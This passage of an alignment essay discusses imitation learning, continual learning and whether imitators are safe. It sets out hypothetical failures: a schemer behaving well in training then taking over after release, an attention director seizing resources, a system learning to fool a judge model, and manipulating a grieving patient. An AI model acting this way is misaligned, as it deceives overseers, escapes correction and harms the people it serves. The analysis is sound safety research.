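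Experiments in the same paper are consistent with the analysis. The researchers trained imitators on the behaviour of expert programs in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, and varied how long each task lasted. After they scaled the scores for length, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as the tasks got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Small experiments with text generation gave broadly similar results, which the paper calls "more nuanced".

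The better guarantee depends on conditions that human writing meets only in part:

- The learner must use one rule throughout, instead of a separate rule for each step. Language models do this.
- The demonstrator must be predictable. People often aren't, and for an unpredictable demonstrator the quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step carries a cost. It becomes linear again if single departures are recoverable in roughly the sense that Ross and colleagues describe.
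- The set of policies must include the demonstrator's own. This is the most doubtful condition for a model of human writers, because what people write depends on things they saw and considered but never recorded. The paper extends its main results to cases where the condition fails, but it does not study them in depth.

Whether a system can notice and undo its mistakes matters more than the length of the work. Length alone does not make failure inevitable, and multiplying a per-token error rate by the square of a document's length produces an alarming number that means very little.

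Judgments about importance look worse than programming here, because a failed test exposes many programming mistakes. Suppose an AI system spends a month sorting complaints to a hospital, and on the third day it writes in its notes that complaints about waiting times are mostly venting. It reads that note every morning. On the tenth day a man complains that he waited six hours with chest pain, and the system puts his letter on the pile it no longer reads closely. No error message appears, and the evidence that would correct the note is in that pile. In the notation above, $u$ is almost all of the remaining month.

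### Copying someone who is still learning

Suppose the imitator never makes this kind of mistake and always behaves as the demonstrator would have when the training data ended. After ten years the two would still behave differently, because the demonstrator would have changed as a doctor and learned new concepts.

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that an imitator frozen after training cannot reproduce this process. He meant a demanding kind of continual learning, in which the learner has to gain new concepts as well as facts, build further concepts on them, and work out things nobody has shown it. His central examples are the human brain and game-playing programs that start from random settings and become experts. In both, he says, an update rule permanently changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the learner does. He says no system of notes could replace the 20 years in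 which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

He builds the argument around a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. For each position $s$ and move $a$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the points it can expect from then on, and it mostly plays the move with the highest estimate. In the simplest version of its learning rule, after a move that scores $r$ points and leads to position $s'$, it makes the correction

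$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later points. If the network expected 2 points from a move, then scored 1 and now expects 3 more, it moves its estimate from 2 towards 4. This is temporal-difference learning. A deep Q-network stores its estimates in its weights, so every correction changes the weights.

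The argument then goes as follows.

1. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, watches a deep Q-network play Breakout over a million iterations, from its first random moves to skilled play. The transformer learns to predict the next move.
2. Developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by producing the likeliest next move, over and over.
3. Two learning algorithms are now involved. One trained the transformer to predict moves, and it has stopped. The other is the temporal-difference rule that was improving the deep Q-network.
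4. To keep improving as the deep Q-network would, the frozen transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes with its activations alone, meaning the temporary numbers it computes while it reads.
5. Byrnes does not believe it could. Over the next ten million moves, he expects the real deep Q-network to discover play unlike anything in the record, and the transformer to discover nothing of the kind.

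He does not think imitation is impossible in principle. To make the point, he compares the transformer with an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. This theoretical method considers every possible program and favours short ones that fit the data. It would need a computer that nobody can build.

| | Ideal imitator (Solomonoff induction) | Transformer trained to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| What it can choose from | Every computable algorithm | Whatever one pass through a trained transformer can compute |
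| What it is copying | A deep Q-network with its update rule | The same |
| What it ends up with, given unlimited data | The deep Q-network itself, including its learning | The transformer that comes closest |

The ideal imitator would keep learning because its candidates include the correct learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks a real transformer has no candidate close enough, and that searching for one would take far too much computation. He says even ambitious searches over learning algorithms explore about 100 bits of possibilities, far fewer than it takes to write such an algorithm down. The only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to run them, and a developer who does that is running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

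### The sealed datacenter

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed this datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses with a virtual world would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. To test whether language models could do the same, he imagines putting a textbook on an entirely new field into a model's context window (the text it can read at once) without changing its weights. He is confident that the model could not criticise or extend the field. If he is right, longer context windows alone won't produce a country of geniuses that can be left on its own for a century.

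Byrnes allows that future models might match what the human geniuses could do in one minute, since people learn very little in that time. He also cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how a model can imitate a few steps of weight updates while it reads.

Byrnes limits his claim. It does not mean that language models are stupid or could never scale to superintelligence, and it leaves open how much today's leading models owe to imitation and how much to reward training. He accepts that a working system could repeatedly collect new data and retrain a model on it, but says the learning would then come from that loop. When a reader asked why he spoke of language models in general if his argument was about imitation, Byrnes agreed that he had been a bit sloppy. He then distinguished that argument from his broader belief that no training method, including reward training, can teach a frozen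 model to imitate a long course of learning.

One reader argued that the obstacle is the transformer rather than imitation, because a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of learning steps in a row, however it was trained. A network with a large enough memory that it rewrites as it goes could in principle do better. Byrnes agreed that this is possible in principle, but he thinks no such network would be practical to train or run.

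### Notes and serial depth

Several readers replied that a language model does not have to do all its learning in one pass. It can write notes such as "next time I see a bug like this, look here first" and read them later. Developers already rely on this when a model summarises its work near the end of its context window so it can carry on.

Byrnes answered with another thought experiment. Suppose we train a model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, because the subject's concepts only make sense together. A reader who doesn't understand matrices, for example, can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. Months of study change a human student's brain, so she can eventually understand sentences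 that meant nothing to her at the start. But if she sent her notes back to her earlier self, her earlier self couldn't follow them any more than the textbooks. He says the model is always in the position of that earlier self because its weights never change.

The best reply is that writing tokens gives a model more serial depth, the number of computing steps that can build on one another. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of reasoning can have no more steps than the model has layers. But when the model writes a token, the top layer's result goes back in at the bottom, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million layer-steps in a row. It could work out what a matrix does, write a clear explanation, and use that explanation as a starting point for understanding eigenvectors. The stored activations for the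 explanation would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

Byrnes replied that the explanation would just be more textbook material, and if no textbook could make eigenvectors clear to such a model in one pass, no notes could either. His opponent thought a suitable explanation might well exist for a near-future model, especially if reward training taught the model to write explanations suited to itself and to try another when one failed. That process might be slow and messy, as it was when humans invented linear algebra.

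Both sides are partly right, I think, about the mechanism, though the phrase "fresh eyes", which Byrnes uses, overstates his case.

The model keeps the activations it computed for earlier text, and its higher layers can reuse them, so it does not start from nothing at each token. But new understanding can reach the bottom layers only as written tokens, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. It is an empirical question whether tokens can carry a web of new concepts back to those layers, and Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

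The existing evidence is hard to interpret. One reader pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert programming, which includes finding its way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person would have to learn during such a task, but a model that has read billions of lines of code can combine things it already knows. That may be true, but it means success on long tasks can hardly count as evidence against his view. His own evidence has a similar weakness, because the reports he cites of models falling back on familiar concepts in very original work are about the models of early 2026.

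### Students that watch a learner

Researchers working on algorithm distillation are trying to do what Byrnes says is impractical. Laskin and colleagues began this work in 2022 by training a transformer on the full learning histories of game-playing agents, hoping it would learn how the agents improved as well as which moves they made.

Byrnes thinks these studies confuse learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an evening finding the way through a maze can then walk through it in a minute. She has learned the route, but her speed is no evidence of how she would cope with a different maze. As a test, he proposes stopping the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play and seeing whether the student goes on to beat everything in the record.

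One reader thought an existing system had already passed, citing a graph that showed the student improving far beyond its teacher. But the graph covered only the beginning of the teacher's training, and the student had probably learned from a record about eight times longer. The reader conceded the point. He also cited OmniRL, a system trained on large numbers of artificial tasks, which adapts to new tasks of a different kind but does not beat good agents trained specifically for them.

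A much smaller experiment shows that an imitator can learn at least a simple learning rule. Another reader trained a small recurrent network to copy UCB, a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning sensibly up to step 100. This informal notebook result is unsurprising, because UCB only has to track how often it has tried each machine and that machine's average payout. For ten machines that is 20 numbers, while a deep Q-network updates hundreds of thousands of weights. The experiment counts against the strongest reading of Byrnes's title but does not affect his point about scale.

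### Changing the weights

The most practical objection comes from some of Byrnes's critics, who agree that the weights must change but expect modest improvements to periodic fine-tuning to be enough for continual learning. A model could learn something in its context window, write down what it learned, and then train on its own writing, so that the next version starts with the knowledge built in. One known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities.

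In February 2026, the company Sakana AI released Doc-to-LoRA, a faster way to do this. It builds on a technique that adapts a model by adding a small set of extra weights. Fine-tuning normally finds those weights through many rounds of training. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network that takes in a document and produces the weights almost at once. The model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its prompt.

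Byrnes called such ideas cool but did not think they met his standard. Doubt is reasonable because the method moves what a model has gained from reading into its weights. If the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook while reading it, storing the result won't add the missing understanding. A reader suggested that much larger sets of extra weights might have room for new fields of knowledge. They might, but the model would also need a rule for filling them well. *Nested Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, instead lets parts of a network change at different speeds, as parts of the brain seem to.

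Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. A reader cited a mathematics system, then two days old, as a sign that this might work. Byrnes replied that time would tell, but that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks whether a proof is valid, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one.

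In a separate exchange, a critic proposed starting with a system that already has a good method of continual learning, then using imitation to adjust that method until the system changes over time as a particular person does. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if human learning is among the methods that the system can represent. But no one has such a system, so the proposal assumes a solution to most of the problem. The proposal is attractive for its possible effect on the system's values. It might not be an attractive way to gain ability alone, since other methods of learning would probably need fewer resources.

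### Whose standards guide new learning

Byrnes's argument is about ability, but it has a consequence for values. Every update rule includes a test of what counts as an improvement, such as the score for the deep Q-network. If a system gets its first concepts from human writing and its later ones from another update rule, that rule's test shapes the later concepts, whether or not the original writers would have approved of them.

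In a hypothetical example from the same debate, people play Pac-Man but are kind to the ghosts, and a program learns to play by copying them. The program is kind to the ghosts too, until its developers train it further to improve its score. Kindness lowers the score, so the program soon stops being kind. It had imitated the players correctly, and the record of their games reflected their standard, but the score did not take that standard into account.

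In the forms of continual learning above, the standards are seldom the demonstrator's. A model rewarded for notes that help it later will learn to keep the notes that raise its score. A system that trains on its own proofs after Lean has checked them has a strict standard of correctness but no standard of importance, because Lean checks only whether a theorem follows. One reader suggested that a line of models learns from release to release as users complain and developers adjust. This is also learning, and its standards are those of the users and the company.

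New learning does not always change values. People constantly revise their beliefs after surprises without changing what they want, and an update rule that only improved predictions might leave a system's aims unchanged. Byrnes thinks this comparison is weaker for language models, which do not separate beliefs from desires as people do. Another participant argued that people who pursue an intermediate goal intensely often notice when it no longer serves what they care about, and pull back. A system might do the same, but it would be checking against its current standards, and after enough updates, the rule it is supposed to be checking would have partly shaped those standards.

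A system that learned the way a particular person learns would avoid some of this drift, because her standards would shape how it changed as well as where it started. Both would change their minds about some things, and developers could compare them over a month or a year. The critic who proposed this does not expect the match to hold for 1,000 years, and points out that nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what the right answer would be.

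## Whether a good imitator needs goals of its own

Some researchers worry that even an imitator that copies people very well could go wrong, because predicting people is hard and the part of the system that does it might need goals of its own. Such a system could reproduce human reasoning for years while part of it pursued an aim that no human writer had.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the strongest case against this worry. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let it die out if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such a disaster has to give a plausible account of every step leading to it.

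When Vasco Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could, so history doesn't show what people would do if they had the chance. Grilo replied that people given $10 million would rarely take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would be similarly cautious. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion without other people's consent, provided they could actually get and spend it. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't be that powerful.

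Barnett seems to be right about control. The claim about extinction is better supported, because most people want themselves and their families to stay alive, and establishing that doesn't require evidence from someone who has ruled the world. But Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion that some people want humanity to die out, and an imitator of those people might want it too. A language model's training data includes their writing along with everyone else's, so its safety depends partly on whom it is imitating at the time.

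### The attention director

The argument most relevant to standards of importance was first made about superintelligences that only answer questions. People often proposed building one because they thought it would need no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that it would need goals "in order to decide how to think", since it would have to choose what information to gather and which methods to use. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators.

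1. To imitate people, a system has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choosing where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Something in the system must make these choices with a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part that directs attention will realise this and do it.

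Suppose a system has to predict a doctor's diagnosis from a 900-page patient record but has time to examine only 50 pages closely. Some process has to choose those pages. If accuracy were that process's only goal and it could act on the world, it might try to get more computers or make doctors always write the same thing, because either could make the predictions more accurate.

Cohen and Hutter reply to the last two steps. They note that seizing control makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas making a prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main point concerns the attention director, which needs a model of what each of its choices leads to in order to pursue any goal. They describe two candidates for this model.

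| | Model N | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| What a choice affects | Only the computation that produces the prediction | A computer on Earth, and through it possibly the rest of the world |
| What follows from choosing the blood tests | The system examines the blood tests, and its prediction becomes more or less accurate | The state of a chip in a datacenter changes, which affects the prediction and might affect the building and the people in it |
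| Where the model stops | When the prediction is finished | It can continue afterwards |

Both models can include the detailed knowledge of doctors and hospitals that the system needs to predict them, but only Model M includes a way for the director's choices to change them.

1. Before a prediction is finished, the director's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. Engineers work hard to make computers behave this way.
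2. Anything that happens after the prediction is irrelevant to the director's goal, so Model N leaves out nothing it needs.
3. The two models therefore account for past experience equally well.
4. Model M is more complicated, because it has to describe a link between choices and the outside world that the director has never observed.
5. A learner that favours simple explanations will end up with Model N. Its director will not see taking over the world as an option, and will have no reason to look for one.

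*Dreams of Friendliness* contains a possible objection to the first step. Yudkowsky points out that even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by tiny amounts, and that chaos can magnify tiny movements into large effects. But Cohen and Hutter need only that the director has not noticed any effect, not that the computer is perfectly isolated, and a director with Model N would not look for one.

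A better objection is that the link in Model M requires nothing extra. A good model of Earth already includes the computer on which the system runs, so it should include the effects of the director's choices. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of Earth includes only the choice the director actually makes. To choose between the blood tests and the nursing notes, the director has to work out what would follow from each, including the one it will reject. In Model M, this means finding the right computer within a model of the whole planet and changing its state to match each option. The laws of physics don't specify how to make that change, so the model needs an additional rule.

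The size of the effect depends on how long the rule is. A standard way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to halve a model's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. If the rule takes $k$ bits and both models fit the director's experience $D$ equally well, the odds stay where they started, as they did for the two standards in the hospital reviews:

$$\frac{P(N\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(M)}=2^{k}.$$

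With 30 bits, Model N is about a billion times as likely as Model M, so here the starting odds favour safety.

This is a good answer to the argument as stated, but it is less certain for actual neural networks, which don't count bits, and it relies on a goal that ends with each prediction. When a language model edits files, its next input includes the results, which are evidence that its output changes the world. Imitation training does little to make the model use that evidence for planning, because the loss depends only on how well it predicts the recorded token. If developers then reward it for what happens after it acts, something like Model M becomes useful.

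Even a director with Model N has a standard for what is important, and that standard may differ from a human's. To predict a doctor's diagnosis, the director might look for a telltale phrase in the referral letter rather than for what is wrong with the patient. Cohen and Hutter's reply rules out a motive for taking over the world, but a system without such a motive can still judge relevance badly.

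### Plans and pretence

In January 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must have that ability somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, which they call the rational subroutine argument, this internal planner discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, so it seeks control.

They reply that predicting people requires simulating human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, and wouldn't use every resource in reach. The planner also only produces a plan, which is a set of values in memory. If the system is predicting how a manager would get some computers built, the planner might work out which emails to send and which payments to make, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails.

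This second reply is less reassuring when developers connect a model's output to real email and bank accounts. Even then, an accurate imitator would carry out a plan the manager might have followed.

The deceptive alignment argument, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019, describes a more elaborate failure, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in that work involve reward-trained agents, so they construct a version for imitators. In their version, one part of the network simulates people, and another, the schemer, has a goal of its own. Bad predictions would lead training to change the schemer's weights. To avoid this, the schemer lets the simulation answer during training, then takes over after release.

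Cohen and Hutter argue that the schemer in this story needs two beliefs that training gives it no reason to form. It must believe that the world continues after the next change to its weights, and that the network developers later release is itself. Existing planning programs work well without representing their own identity.

The other gap is in explaining how the schemer would survive training. During training it only approves the simulation's answer, and, as Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." Its weights would lower the loss more if they helped with prediction, so training should gradually repurpose them. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings, then gradually loses its ability to recognise artists when it is trained only on pictures.

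The argument is not presented as conclusive. It depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated if the same weights serve both the schemer and the simulation. It also shows only the direction of the training pressure, so a schemer might survive if training ended early enough. The point about beliefs depends less on design, but it is weaker for a model trained on a lot of text about how developers train and release language models.

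Cohen and Hutter reject three other arguments. Christiano's is that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Krueger's is that a learner might mistake human behaviour for optimal behaviour. The third, which Cohen and Hutter draw from a story by Branwen, is that a model might act out a story about a superintelligence.

### Predicting people and being like them

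A system can predict people accurately without resembling them inside, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list whose entries each show a number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could start with the primes and multiply them. A language model is given 8,633 first, so it has to find the factors, which no one can do when the primes are very large.

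A woman needs no skill to get a date wrong, but a system needs a good enough model of her to predict that she will. Yudkowsky compares the system to an actress who plays an error-prone character. Guessing the character's errors correctly does not imply that the actress makes as many herself.

He concludes that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and that it would be surprising if the resulting systems thought as people do. Even critics of the essay mostly accepted the first conclusion. Several disputed his argument for the second, which relied partly on prediction being harder than being human. One reader replied that the tasks people face also reward more intelligence than people have, and that a different way of thinking would come from a different task rather than a harder one. That seems right, but prediction is a different task, so the second conclusion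 may still be true. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments are consistent with it, since their models found correct paths while writing logs that did not describe a valid search of the maze.

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about behaviour, so none of this refutes it. A language model turns a prediction into an action mechanically, by picking a token according to the probabilities it computes. If it accurately predicts what a kind person would write, it writes as a kind person would, however strange its inner workings. The difference between predicting a person and resembling one matters once the predictions stop being accurate, or once developers train the system to use abilities that its human characters never had.

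### Whether human-like motives last

Byrnes accepts that pure imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not, and he rejects Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence, he argues that this safety won't last as systems become more capable.

Byrnes sees only two practical ways an AI could achieve impressive things: by imitating skilled people, or by being a consequentialist, which has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He thinks only consequentialism can take a system far beyond its human data. Humans invented science and industry without examples to copy, using much the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa. Developers who want the same from AI will either make language models consequentialist or replace them with something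 else. In both cases Byrnes expects ruthlessness unless someone invents a way to prevent it, because a search for whatever works turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Several readers thought he had overlooked a third possibility. People pursue goals persistently, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that began by imitating people might keep something like their motives while gaining ability through reward training. One reader thought it more than 50% likely that developers could train a good character into a model at the start and maintain it through later training, though he was less sure about superintelligence. Another doubted that social instincts restrain most people this way, since much of human history looks ruthless.

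Byrnes replied that character training of this kind relies on patterns in human writing. Training a model on the sentence "I will be honest" makes it more honest because people who write this usually go on to be honest. If they had always gone on to lie, the same training would make the model less honest. As new learning moves the weights away from what they learned from human text, he expects these patterns to fade and the training to stop working. Developers could have a separate, unchanging model judge the system's behaviour, but he thinks a system under strong pressure to satisfy the judge would learn to fool it, and that weak pressure would eventually fail to correct its drift.

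His reply is strongest for something like the sealed datacenter. A system that keeps reading new human writing and working with people would constantly refresh those patterns, and its motives might last much longer. Nobody has built the sealed datacenter, so the dispute can't yet be tested directly.

### Inaccurate copies, new situations and reward

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers one outcome, human extinction, and one kind of system, an imitator that copies people well. The KL divergence gives some idea of how well it has to copy them. Let $E$ be anything that people never do in the situations covered by training, and let $K$ be the divergence from people to imitator over a whole run of work. An imitator that gives $E$ probability $q(E)$ has only $1-q(E)$ left for everything people actually do, which costs it at least $-\log(1-q(E))$. Therefore

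$$q(E)\le 1-e^{-K}.$$

If $K$ is 0.001, at most one run in 1,000 will include something people never do. But $K$ adds up over a run, so a divergence of 0.01 per token makes $K$ equal to 10 after 1,000 tokens. The limit then rises to 99.995%, which is too high to offer any useful protection.

A weak guarantee does not make disaster likely. Most departures from human behaviour are nonsense, and taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent actions that all served the same end. The conclusion about extinction therefore probably holds even if the imitation is moderately inaccurate. Value drift does not require a coordinated series of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, and one bad note was enough to cause drift in the system that misfiled hospital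 complaints.

The limit above does not apply in situations unlike any in training. An imitator with more power than any person has had would be in such a situation, and would have to generalise from what it learned from people. It would probably still treat human extinction as terrible, because few judgments are so consistent in human writing. This is a reasonable guess, but Cohen and Hutter's argument gives it no further support. There is much less reason for confidence about questions where people disagree or have written little.

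The conclusion does not extend to reward training, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that it does. They consider agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators. Current leading language models go through reward training too, so the paper cannot serve as a safety case for them. Developers often penalise a model during reward training for moving too far from the imitator it started as, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this does not reliably keep the model safe.

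## How a system extends human concepts by its own standards

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to remind patients to take their medicine. The system learned the word "manipulation" from human writing, and in familiar cases it uses the word as people do. Threats, flattery and invented deadlines count, and a plain reminder does not. One patient keeps skipping his heart pills. From two years of his messages, the system predicts that he will take them if the reminder mentions how his late wife used to worry about him. She did worry, and the pills are good for him. Would that message be manipulative?

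The system has to decide which features of the case count. Everything in the message is true, but it works by appealing to his grief, and he doesn't know that the system picked it from hundreds of drafts for that reason. The system also has to weigh a principle against an intuition. The principle that manipulation requires deceit would permit the message, yet many people would find it creepy, so either the principle needs amending or the discomfort is a mistake. The system also has to stop reasoning at some point. It could compare itself to a daughter who says the same thing over dinner, conclude that the message is fine, and send it. With one more step, it might notice that a daughter can't test hundreds of drafts.

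Human writing supports either verdict, so the answer depends on the system's own standards of importance and correctness.

### Philosophy as the extension of concepts

Carlsmith regards this kind of work as philosophy. Philosophers often take a concept that people apply confidently to ordinary cases, propose a general analysis of it, and test the analysis on unusual cases. For example, someone might propose that knowledge is justified true belief. One test case is a man who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time, so the analysis seems to need repair.

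Reflective equilibrium is the method of going back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. Intuitions carry a lot of weight in this process, but people sometimes reject one in favor of a simple and appealing principle, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat decides that it is wrong. Two careful people can start from similar intuitions and reach different conclusions.

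Carlsmith compares the ordinary cases to training data and the unusual ones to distribution shift, in which the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. AI systems will meet many unusual cases, because they will have information and options that no person has had.

Any intelligent species would probably arrive at the same mathematical theorems, but ethics may not work this way. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even if that question has no single correct answer, people may care a great deal that AI systems settle it their way, without being able to say what their way is. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, and leaves open whether it is also correct. Teaching it might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching algebra. One reader warned against making reflective equilibrium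 part of the definition, since philosophers such as Peter Singer have criticised the method.

### Knowing the human way and following it

A very capable system could predict exactly what a panel of thoughtful nurses would say about the widower's message, and send it anyway. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the capability to do the philosophy people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, though it may not arrive early enough for the systems that help with safety research. Disposition worries him more. It is also hard to train, because ethics provides so little feedback. No later event shows whether an ethical view about pigs was right, the way the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was.

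He calls a system's slightly inhuman version of honesty "schmonesty", and its slightly inhuman way of extending concepts "schmilosophy". Neither has to match the human version exactly, but the cases that most need philosophy tend to be edge cases, where a small difference in either one can change the verdict. It may also be impossible to tell which of the two caused the change.

A small invented example shows how a difference in method alone can do this. Suppose two reasoners share the same ten intuitions about lying. Principle A, "never say anything false", fits eight of them. Principle B adds two exceptions, for surprise parties and for murderers who ask where their victim is hiding, and fits all ten. Let $c$ be the price that a reasoner puts on each exception, measured in intuitions. The scores are

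$$A: 8, \qquad B: 10-2c,$$

so a reasoner adopts B if $c$ is below 1 and A if it is above 1. Now a woman with dementia asks, as she does every evening, when her husband will be home. He died years ago. The reasoner with $c=1.5$ has an immediate answer, which is to tell her the truth. The reasoner with $c=0.5$ has to work out whether her case resembles the two exceptions. Nothing in the ten intuitions determines $c$. People's arguments contain some evidence about it, because they show how readily people accept exceptions, but people differ.

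*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) shows how easily training can change the way a model decides new cases. The study used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose an answer to each dilemma under each of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism (the best outcome), deontology (duties and prohibitions), and virtue ethics (character). In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two answers were to spare him.

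An and Du then used rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed, using one framework at a time, and tested it on 50 new ones with a neutral prompt. Their score divides one point among the three frameworks according to how well the model's choices fit each. Training on utilitarian answers raised the utilitarian share from 0.207 to 0.964, and training on deontological answers raised the deontological share from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not raise its share above the starting value of 0.586. These are the best scores the model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated. Even so, 119 examples were enough to make the same starting model answer new dilemmas differently depending on the framework used in training.

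### Manipulation, and why the system often cannot ask

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems must extend well. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating people. Direct brainwashing is easy to classify, but emotional rhetoric is not, and philosophers have only a rough account of how manipulating people differs from respecting their autonomy.

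Human norms about manipulation developed among people who could predict one another only moderately well. Parents can predict young children better than the children can predict them, and advertisers have some advantage over customers. A superintelligent system would have a much greater advantage over everyone. Even if it were committed to avoiding manipulation, it would foresee how people would respond to each thing it might say, so it would constantly face questions about manipulation.

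Carlsmith gives three reasons why it will often fail for the system to ask people what they consider acceptable. The situation may be too complicated to explain, as with an interaction that runs through a million bots and a strange data structure. There may be no time to ask, or the explanation may itself raise the question of manipulation.

The widower's case shows how the last of these could happen. Suppose the system consults the hospital's ethics committee. It predicts that the committee will say yes if asked, "May I mention his wife, whose concern he valued?", and no if asked, "May I use his grief to change his behaviour?" Both questions describe the case accurately. The system could ask both, but it would still have to choose their order, how much detail to give and which comparisons to include, and it can predict the effects of those choices too. It therefore already needs a standard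 of fair influence to describe the case fairly.

A committee could avoid some of this by reading the drafts and framing the question itself. That works for a reminder about pills, but less well when the committee needs the system's help to understand what is happening.

### How far the worry goes

Carlsmith thinks other writers have sometimes taken this kind of worry too far. The worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone, escaping its developers' control or lying about its motives, are easy to classify as wrong. A system could have odd views about emotional rhetoric and still never do any of these things. But he notes that a system committed to honesty might reflect on that commitment, decide it was a mistake, and start deceiving people.

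Carlsmith also argues that a system's concepts have to withstand only the pressure that the system actually puts on them, rather than unlimited pressure. He is replying to Yudkowsky, who has argued that developers could not even build an AI that maximised paperclips as they understand the word, because the search for more paperclips would drive it towards objects that it counts as paperclips and people don't. A system that checks its statements for honesty while doing some other job puts much less pressure on the concept than one trying to be as honest as possible. Some pressure remains, though, since a system that finds one plan blocked may look for the nearest plan that its concept of honesty allows.

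Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable. If someone who values life cannot decide whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, the features that make the case hard may make it matter less. People make ethical mistakes, some of them serious, and can often correct them later. Mistakes are more dangerous when they become permanent, which could happen with early decisions about settling space or governing a world with advanced AI.

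Carlsmith suggests that developers first build systems that don't go rogue, and then use them to help work out the subtler questions. He admits that manipulation does not fit this order well, because the systems that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

### Feedback, persuasion and disagreement

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, argued in the comments that Carlsmith's essay understates the difficulty. Human philosophers would have to write or judge the training examples, which is slow and expensive, and no experiment could check the results. AI systems might therefore overtake people in most fields while their philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the systems to recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows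 from it, but he expects them to lack that insight too.

He also doubts that human judgment is a safe target for a superhuman optimiser. A system rewarded for arguments that philosophers approve of can learn to make better arguments, but it can also learn what philosophers fail to notice, so training itself can teach it to manipulate them.

Wei Dai's other objection is about whose philosophy the system should learn. Philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or try to reproduce the whole range of traditions or some compromise between them. Wei Dai finds none of these attractive. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the general question of whom AI should be aligned to and takes no strong position on it, so the objection remains unanswered.

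The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is for philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best systems to grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write.

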